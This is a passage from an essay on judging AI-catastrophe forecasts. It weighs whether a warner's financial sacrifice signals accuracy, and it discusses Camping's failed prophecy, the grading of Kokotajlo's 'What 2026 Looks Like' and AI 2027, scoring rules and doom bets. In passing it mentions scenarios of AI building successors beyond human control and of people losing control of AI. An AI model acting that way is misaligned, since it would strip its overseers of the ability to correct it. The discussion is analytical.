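Suppose the speaker moves her estimate from 5% to 12%. She should be able to say why. Good reasons would be that he has seen unreleased systems or that his earlier forecasts came true. If her only reason is the shares he gave up, she should keep just the small increase that greater confidence in his sincerity can justify.

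Without its speaker, Coxon's best-known sentence becomes "people who build AI believe that it could kill everyone by 2030", which contains no argument. The danger may still be real, but a reader who wants to assess it has to look for the reasoning elsewhere, for example in Hubinger's point about AI that builds its own successors.

Newport tries to reconstruct the reasoning. He takes the warnings to be about programs that repeatedly ask a language model what to do next and then do it. He thinks the dangerous ones have hacking tools, few restrictions, and permission to run for days without supervision. He thinks they can do enormous harm and that companies should stop developing them, but he doesn't believe they can become superintelligent on their own, because language models' abilities are too uneven and limited. This disagreement is useful because evidence can settle it. But he gives his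 reason in half a sentence, and it concerns the abilities of language models, whereas Hubinger is worried about what later systems might build. Newport also speculates that a quasi-religious ideology drives the companies' leaders, and places himself among computer scientists "without formal connections to Silicon Valley". The reader should set those remarks aside too, because the second is a claim to have nothing to gain.

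Judging a forecast without considering who made it loses some information. If the forecast rests on unpublished test results, nobody outside the company can check it, so who is speaking matters a great deal. That is why the reader considers the speaker afterwards.

### Losses that nobody reports

People can react only to sacrifices they have heard about. Suppose Diana resigns from an AI company two months before she would have received $400,000 in shares, and her warning makes the front page. Three years earlier, Omar turned down a job at the same company because he thought its work was dangerous, and stayed at a university, where he earns $1 million a year less. He has given up $3 million, but no newspaper has written about it because he never had anything to hand back.

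If Diana puts the chance of a catastrophe at 50% and Omar puts it at 5%, a reader who goes by visible sacrifice will side with Diana. Yet Omar has given up more, and each of them may have acted on a forecast, on conscience or on both. Sceptics can also make sacrifices that go unnoticed. A researcher who stops believing in the danger may leave a well-paid safety job because she no longer thinks the work is useful, and reporters are unlikely to present this as a sacrifice.

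The experiments support this prediction less directly than the others, because Kraft-Todd and colleagues compared volunteers who acted with volunteers who didn't, not a large sacrifice with a small one. But a reader can correct for the effect of vivid losses on her without knowing how strongly they affect people in general. Before she changes her mind, she can ask what someone with the opposite opinion would have had to give up to act on it, and whether she would have heard about it. If she wouldn't have, the lack of such stories is very weak evidence that such people don't exist. When she compares two known sacrifices, she should work out what share of their wealth each person expected to lose.

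### Arguments from people who paid nothing

Listeners can also be too hard on speakers who have made no sacrifice. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists* reports two experiments in which telling participants that a researcher had a conflict of interest lowered their opinion of a scientific claim as much as telling them that the evidence for it was flawed. This was true of college students and of a sample much closer to the American population. But when participants already knew that the research was flawed, an accusation of misconduct made no further difference. As with the solar volunteers, information about the speaker mattered less once people had better information.

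It can be reasonable to discount a claim because of a conflict of interest. A scientist paid by a drug company may have left out the trials that failed, and a reader can't see what is missing. But this is a reason to doubt what she reports, not a calculation that anyone can repeat. Readers of AI warnings can separate testimony from argument in the same way. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan is testimony, so his position and interests matter. His claim that AI systems might build successors that people can't control is an argument, and its strength doesn't depend on whether he has resigned, been promoted or never worked in AI.

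Past failed predictions can also distract readers. Jones lists several by technology leaders, including Bill Gates's forecast in 2004 that spam would be gone within two years. These are a fair reason not to take technology leaders at their word. But Gates was promising a solution, and his mistake is little evidence about whether someone else is right about a danger in 2026. Jones accepts that AI could help to build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, so he also has to judge some of the warnings on their merits.

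People may judge a speaker with mixed motives more harshly than one who is plainly selfish. In *The tainted altruism effect*, Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022) repeated two earlier experiments with 501 people and confirmed that observers consider a choice less ethical when its motives are both altruistic and commercial than when they are purely selfish. Amodei sells AI and says he wants to protect people from it, while Huang sells chips and opposes a slowdown. Some listeners may therefore find Amodei more objectionable than Huang. The experiments measured moral approval rather than belief, so it is uncertain whether these listeners would also find his arguments less convincing.

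A reader can check herself for this by imagining that Huang had warned of extinction and Amodei had called the warning untrue, then asking whether either argument now seems better or worse. She could reasonably be more confident that Huang meant his warning, because it would be more surprising coming from him. But if the reasoning itself seems stronger when Huang gives it, she has let the speaker affect her judgment of the argument.

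## Testing whether forecasters who pay are more often right

In the best-documented case of people who sacrificed something to make a forecast, they were all wrong. Yet readers who give a forecast extra weight because the speaker made a sacrifice for it assume that such speakers tend to be right.

### Harold Camping's followers

Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California, announced that Judgement Day would fall on 21 May 2011. Some of his followers made large sacrifices to spread his prediction. Newspapers reported that Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transit worker, had spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements.

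Shortly before 21 May, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016), in *The economics of faith*, offered Camping's followers choices between $5 paid before that date and larger sums, up to $500, paid after it. They made the same offers to Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect Christ to return but don't name a day. The sample was small, a few dozen people. Nearly all of Camping's followers took the $5, however large the later payment, while the Adventists were generally willing to wait for a modest increase.

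Someone who prefers $5 today to $500 in four weeks, and isn't desperate for cash, must think he has less than a 1% chance of being able to use the later money. The comparison with the Adventists makes other explanations unlikely, since they were presumably just as impatient and as doubtful that a stranger would send them $500.

The researchers treated faith as something people choose partly for its rewards, as in Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is prudent because heaven is worth so much. If so, fewer people should act on their faith as doing so becomes more expensive. But raising the later payment hardly changed what Camping's followers chose.

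Harold Camping's followers were about as sincere as anyone can be shown to be, but the world did not end on 21 May 2011 as he had predicted. Camping had worked out the date from passages in the Bible, which gave his followers no information about when the world would end. An outsider who became certain of their sincerity therefore had no reason to change her own estimate. AI researchers have much better evidence than Camping did, so his failure isn't a guide to how often they will be wrong. But a listener can't tell from how much a forecaster is willing to lose whether the forecast rests on good evidence.

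### Whether a sacrifice makes people cling to a forecast

A sacrifice might even make someone's later forecasts worse, if he can't bear to admit that it was for nothing. The usual evidence for this is *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and their paid observers secretly joined a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucers. One of her followers, the doctor Charles Laughead, lost his job at a university health centre for promoting her teachings. According to the book, when neither the flood nor the saucers came, the committed believers kept their faith and began seeking converts. Festinger explained this as an attempt to relieve *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with what one has done or seen.

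Laughead seemed to fit the theory perfectly. On the night the saucers failed to arrive, he said that he had burned every bridge and that "I can't afford to doubt."

Thomas Kelly read the researchers' recently unsealed notes and disputes most of this account in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025). The group had been seeking converts for months before the date. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and the 24 volumes of teachings that her later followers compiled never defend the prophecy. Laughead made his speech because Riecken, whom the group revered as "Brother Henry", had pretended to be losing his faith and begged for help. Martin announced that the group's goodness had called off the flood only after Riecken came back into the house and said his doubts were gone.

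Kelly also lists studies of other groups, including Jehovah's Witnesses and a Baha'i sect, in which failed predictions generally reduced people's conviction or their efforts to recruit. He argues that scholars have overestimated how well such groups survive because the ones that collapse are harder to find and study. His paper is recent and relies on his own selection from the notes, which other historians may read differently. He also accepts that Martin and the Laugheads, after dropping the failed prediction, kept the belief in messages from aliens that had produced it.

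People who give up a great deal for a forecast may be more able to revise it than many textbooks suggest. But a listener should check whether they revise their general picture of the world or only the predicted date.

### What Daniel Kokotajlo predicted in 2021

Among people who have risked a large sum to speak about AI, Kokotajlo has by far the longest written record. In 2024 he refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers, believing this would cost his family most of its wealth. In August 2021, before he joined OpenAI and more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story describing each year from 2022 to 2026.

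*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of the essay's predictions for its first three years, marking 19 as right, nine as ambiguous or partly right, and seven as wrong. The essay was less accurate for later years, with seven of nine predictions right for 2022 but only seven of 16 for 2024. The grader spent about an hour on the scoring, relied mostly on intuition, and changed some scores after comments from Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo.

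The best predictions were specific and went beyond what most people expected at the time. Kokotajlo wrote that by 2023 AI models would earn enough to repay their training costs within about a year. He predicted that in 2025 developers would focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them run longer before answering, in what he called "bureaucracies" of cooperating programs, which are similar to what developers now call agents. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had reasoned step by step about what people could do next with the existing technology, and that he was "kind of" lucky to get the exact years.

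Kokotajlo was wrong about several things outside the laboratory. He expected the shortage of AI chips to ease in 2024 as new factories opened, but it got worse. He also expected AI propaganda to help split the internet into separate ideological systems, which didn't happen. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* adds that the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, two years earlier than in his essay, and that AI first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. The same article says he "got it all right" before qualifying this. Its writer, Scott Alexander, co-wrote the new scenario with Kokotajlo and others.

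Graders can disagree even about whether one of these predictions came true. Kokotajlo predicted that nobody would release a substantially bigger model in 2024. The 2025 evaluation counts this among his most impressive predictions, but Collier told him that developers had trained some bigger models that year. Anyone who wants a single figure for his accuracy must first settle many such disputes.

He wrote the essay before OpenAI hired him and three years before his sacrifice, so neither inside knowledge nor the sacrifice can explain its success. That success is still relevant because it suggests that at least one person who later made a sacrifice to speak was already a good forecaster.

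### What happened to *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo published *AI 2027* in April 2025, a year after he left OpenAI. In the scenario, AI systems take over the programming at a leading company early in 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. It also makes dated predictions about the months before then, so readers can partly test the forecast before the end of 2027.

The authors graded the predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity they calculated how fast it had changed compared with the scenario, so that 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. Some of the results were:

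| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a standard set of programming problems by mid-2025 (it started at 72%) | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation of an AI company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

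Overall, they estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and later that 75% was closer. The first grading would also have produced 75% if they had weighted all 15 numerical predictions equally, because seven of them were about computing power, which had grown roughly on schedule. They weighted each category equally instead because they thought computing power mattered less than what the systems could do. This choice made their forecast look worse, which is some evidence that they graded honestly.

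How accurate a forecast appears can depend heavily on its exact wording. The research organisation METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks take a skilled person. A published graph forecast how this length would grow, but it contained an error. Actual progress was 66% as fast as the line on the graph, and 104% as fast as the line its authors had meant to draw from their model.

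Kokotajlo's dates have moved in both directions since then. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's *median* when they began writing, meaning the date he thought equally likely to be too early or too late. Kokotajlo's estimates moved later during 2025, and in early 2026 he expected AI to automate programming around the end of 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median to the middle of 2028. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, new evidence had moved the forecasters' dates slightly earlier again. By then they thought the world was moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace.

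Newspapers made the first of these changes look bigger than it was. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the Guardian, the Washington Post and others compared the most likely year from the old scenario with a median from the new model. These can differ even for a single forecast. A forecaster might think 2027 is the most likely year for an event, at 25%, but have a median of 2029 because he thinks it will probably happen after 2027.

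Kokotajlo runs an organisation whose influence depends on people taking his forecasts seriously. He still announced later dates, even though this invited headlines such as the Guardian's, which described him as delaying AI's "possible destruction of humanity". Unlike Laughead, he could evidently bear the consequences of doubting the timing. He still holds his broader view that superintelligent AI is coming and may be disastrous, but nothing that happened in 2025 or 2026 clearly contradicted it.

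### Which parts outsiders have checked

Anyone can check the benchmark scores, METR's measurements and the revenue that companies report. Other parts of the grading rely on the authors' own estimates, particularly of *uplift*, which is how much AI speeds up research on AI. They originally overestimated uplift in early 2025, but lowered their estimate after METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was no higher than their original one for the start of the year, so the scenario appeared to be far behind. A reader commented on the post in AI Futures Project's newsletter that there is very little good data on uplift, although much of the scenario depends on it.

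The outside reviews were less independent than they look. A review on the blog Second Thoughts used scores from the authors' grading, and one of the authors corrected its interpretation of them in the comments. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm that had contributed estimates to the original forecast, reviewed the scenario a year after publication and thought, for example, that it had correctly predicted AI systems that were good at hacking. A more hostile critic examined the mathematics behind the dates and found several mistakes. The authors paid him $500 for his work but disagreed that the mistakes undermined their main conclusion.

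All these checks concern how fast AI improves. *AI 2027* is famous for its ending, in which people may lose control of AI, and no outsider can check that yet. Someone who is good at predicting how quickly a technology will improve can still be bad at predicting its effects, just as someone might have predicted the spread of cars but not how they would change cities.

### Why one good record isn't enough

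To test whether forecasters who give something up are more often right, we have to compare them with people who gave up nothing, on the same questions. A few people who risked nothing have answered similar questions. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 expected the best score on the programming problems to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. A forecaster at the blog Planned Obsolescence, who had registered predictions in December 2024, was also somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue. Kokotajlo and his co-authors were too optimistic about benchmark scores as well, but came much closer on revenue. One better answer is little evidence of a general difference, and most of his co-authors had not given up anything.

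Leopold Aschenbrenner, who turned down equity worth close to $1 million, is the nearest thing to a second case. His 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness" predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the series' major predictions as on track, one (that open-source models would fade) as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The record is respectable, but one outsider did the grading, and half of the predictions are unresolved.

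Even two excellent records would prove little, because we picked these forecasters partly for their success. In 2021, many people wrote about the future of AI. If Kokotajlo's essay had been badly wrong, fewer people would have read *AI 2027*, and nobody would have graded the essay so carefully. A fair test would require choosing the forecasters before anyone knew how their forecasts had turned out.

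The test would also need many more forecasts. Suppose people who pay are right 60% of the time on some type of question and people who don't are right 50% of the time, which would be a useful difference. Researchers would need nearly 400 forecasts from each group to have a good chance of detecting it. The forecasts would also have to be fairly independent, whereas most of those in *AI 2027* depend on the same assumption about how fast AI improves. Only a handful of people have given up large amounts of equity to warn about AI, and most of them have published few or no dated forecasts.

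### Making a warning testable

Forecasters who gave something up could help test whether they are more often right by making forecasts that others can score. Coxon's warning gave no probability, so it will not be wrong if everyone is alive in 2030. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years is better but still nearly impossible to test.

Suppose Hubinger's figure is 10% and a sceptic's is 1%. If people survive until 2036, Hubinger had given that outcome a 90% chance and the sceptic 99%. A listener who started out thinking the two were equally likely to be right should, after ten years of waiting, be only about 52% confident in the sceptic. If the catastrophe happens, no one will be left to update. Bolder forecasts are easier to test. After three uneventful years, the same listener would be 77% confident in the sceptic over Marcus Williams of OpenAI, whose reported estimate is 70%.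 But Williams's estimate assumed no regulation or slowdown, so government action could make it impossible to score.

A forecaster can solve much of this problem by also predicting earlier events that he expects on the way to the disaster. Anthropic once predicted that very powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes that it had been more precise and had included intermediate steps. The article then proposes a definition that would let people judge the prediction true or false, sets out what would have to happen on the way, and puts its chance of coming true at about 6%. Other warnings could have similar checks:

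| Warning | What someone could score sooner |
|---|---|
| Coxon: the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030 | An anonymous survey of AI company staff, which someone could run today |
| Hubinger: more than 10% within ten years, from AI that builds its own successors | The chance that by a given date an AI system will develop a better one without human help |
| Hubinger: no plan yet for controlling superintelligence | The chance that independent researchers will accept such a plan by a given date |
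| Williams: 70% within three years without a slowdown | The chance of a specific, serious loss of control in the first year |

The *Brier score*, a common way to grade probability forecasts, is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a pessimist gives a 70% chance that an AI system will complete a month-long research project alone by the end of 2027, and a sceptic gives 20%. If one does, the pessimist scores 0.09 and the sceptic 0.64. If none does, they score 0.49 and 0.04. The result of one question is little evidence of which of them understood the technology better, but their average scores over thirty questions would show it.

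These questions are useful only if people who disagree about the danger also disagree about the answers, as they often do. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected AI to match humans before 2030 generally predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, so benchmark results are also evidence about when AI will match humans. But people can agree about the scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and the company Mechanize, who disagree about how closely benchmarks track progress towards human-level AI. Scoring their benchmark predictions would not show which is right. Similarly, a good score on questions about capability is little evidence that a forecaster is right about danger, so forecasters who fear a loss of control should also make predictions about control.

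### Stakes that depend on the outcome

Someone who gives up shares to issue a warning loses the same amount whether or not the warning comes true. An *outcome-dependent stake* is a payment whose size or direction depends on whether the forecast comes true. Suppose a ticket costs £40 and pays £100 if an AI system passes a certain test by 2028. Someone who cares only about the money should buy it if he thinks the chance is above 40%, and not if he thinks it is lower. Buying the ticket is therefore evidence of how likely he thinks the event is. Anna's sacrifice couldn't provide that evidence, because she acted on conscience.

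The buyer also has an incentive to check his reasoning before he pays, because a mistake will cost him money. Giving up his shares would have cost Coxon the same whether his forecast was careful or careless. Publishing a forecast with dates also gives the forecaster a stake in being right, through reputation instead of money. *AI 2027* will make Kokotajlo look foolish if AI stalls, a risk he would have avoided by issuing a general warning.

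People who offer such stakes are sometimes wrong. The programmer Victor Taelin said he would bet up to 100k that his small company would have AGI by the end of 2025, which he defined as an algorithm that proves theorems as competently as he does. *2025 in AI predictions* marks the prediction as false. An offer to bet is good evidence that someone is confident, but confidence is evidence of accuracy only if the person has tended to win earlier bets.

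Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect after winning, so he has to be paid first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and published the terms on his blog. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately. If unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Camping's followers were similarly offered $5 before the date or a much larger sum after it.

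Yudkowsky has in effect taken out a 13-year loan that he need not repay if the world ends. Repaying double over 13 years is equivalent to an interest rate of about 5.5% a year above inflation. How much the bet reveals about his beliefs therefore depends on what else he could do with a loan:

- If a pound now and a pound in 2030 were worth the same to him, he should accept only if he thought the chance of doom was at least 50%.
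- If he could borrow elsewhere at 2% above inflation, he would have to repay about $129 on a $100 loan, so he should accept if he thought the chance was at least 35%.
- If he could only borrow at 5.5% or more, he should accept even if he thought there was no danger at all.

Yudkowsky has often said that he expects disaster, and nobody seriously thinks he took the bet because he needed $100. But the example shows why such bets are rare and usually small. At Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of disaster within ten years, the chance of never having to repay justifies only about one percentage point of extra interest a year. Interest rates on many ordinary loans differ by more than that, so nobody could infer Hubinger's belief from such a loan.

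There are other obstacles to betting on AI forecasts. Caplan can collect only if Yudkowsky is alive, solvent and willing to pay in 2030, and he might have earned as much by putting his $100 in a share fund. The pessimist must keep enough money to repay the debt, so if he is careful he can't enjoy the early payment, which defeats its purpose. Someone who already has unspent savings gains almost nothing from having more cash now. The two sides also have to agree on what counts as the end of the world, and many people find it distasteful to bet on it. An employee who bets on her own company's next model may break its rules on confidential information. Refusing to bet on doom is therefore weak evidence of insincerity.

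Bets on AI's progress are much easier to arrange. Aschenbrenner now runs an investment fund that makes money if AI grows as he predicted, while Burry has bet on a fall in AI-related shares. Both men have a financial reason to be right about the market, but neither position depends on whether AI kills anyone.

Some people appear to bet through their life choices instead. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told The Atlantic in 2025 that he doesn't put money into a retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around. If a 35-year-old spends £5,000 a year for ten years instead of saving it, and he is wrong about AI, he might reach 65 with about £130,000 less. This assumes that savings grow 4% a year faster than prices. He loses that money only if the world survives, so his stake depends on the outcome.

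Not saving for retirement is weaker evidence of sincerity than Yudkowsky's bet, because many people fail to save and most of them have never thought about superintelligence. An observer has to know that the person would otherwise have saved. The person may also expect AI to make everyone rich, or own company shares that already provide for old age, and can start saving again at any time without telling anyone. Someone who puts the risk at 10% values his savings and shares only slightly less than a colleague who puts it at zero, so he has no reason to stop saving. Critics who ask why worried researchers still have pensions are therefore right to suspect only those who claim to be nearly certain.

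### What an insider's access could add

Equally sincere forecasters should be more accurate if they know something the public doesn't. In AI, such knowledge often doesn't stay private for long. *AI 2027* imagined that a company would use a powerful model privately for some time, but one reader of the authors' grading guessed that by early 2026 the public was getting the best programming systems only about a month after the companies' own staff. The gap may have widened since then, because OpenAI's employees have used GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company held back from the public in September 2026.

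A listener can test whether an insider's forecast contains private information by comparing it with the forecasts of well-informed outsiders. The mostly academic respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave a figure similar to Hubinger's, so his number alone doesn't suggest that he has seen anything alarming. If everyone at one company suddenly moved from 10% to 40% while outsiders stayed at 10%, secret test results would be a plausible explanation, but so would the influence of a persuasive colleague.

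To tell whether people changed their minds because of a new result or a fashion, it helps to know whether they had access to the same results or only spent time together. If six engineers on a company's testing team become alarmed in the same week, and the sales staff, who hear the same talk in the canteen, do not, a new result is the more likely cause. If alarm is spread evenly among people with and without access to the models, it probably comes from shared arguments, which outsiders can examine for themselves.

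Private information also tends to become public. An insider who has seen an unreleased model can write down what it will be able to do and give the note to a journalist or an official, so that others can compare it with the model after release. If insiders regularly make better short-range forecasts of this kind than outsiders, they can probably see at least a few months further ahead. They may not have the same advantage in forecasting events several years away.

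Anthropic's prediction about early 2027 is a small test of this. The company knew its own plans and unreleased models, while the Redwood Research article, written by someone outside the company, called the prediction very unlikely to come true. Under the article's definition, readers will be able to tell within months whose forecast was closer.
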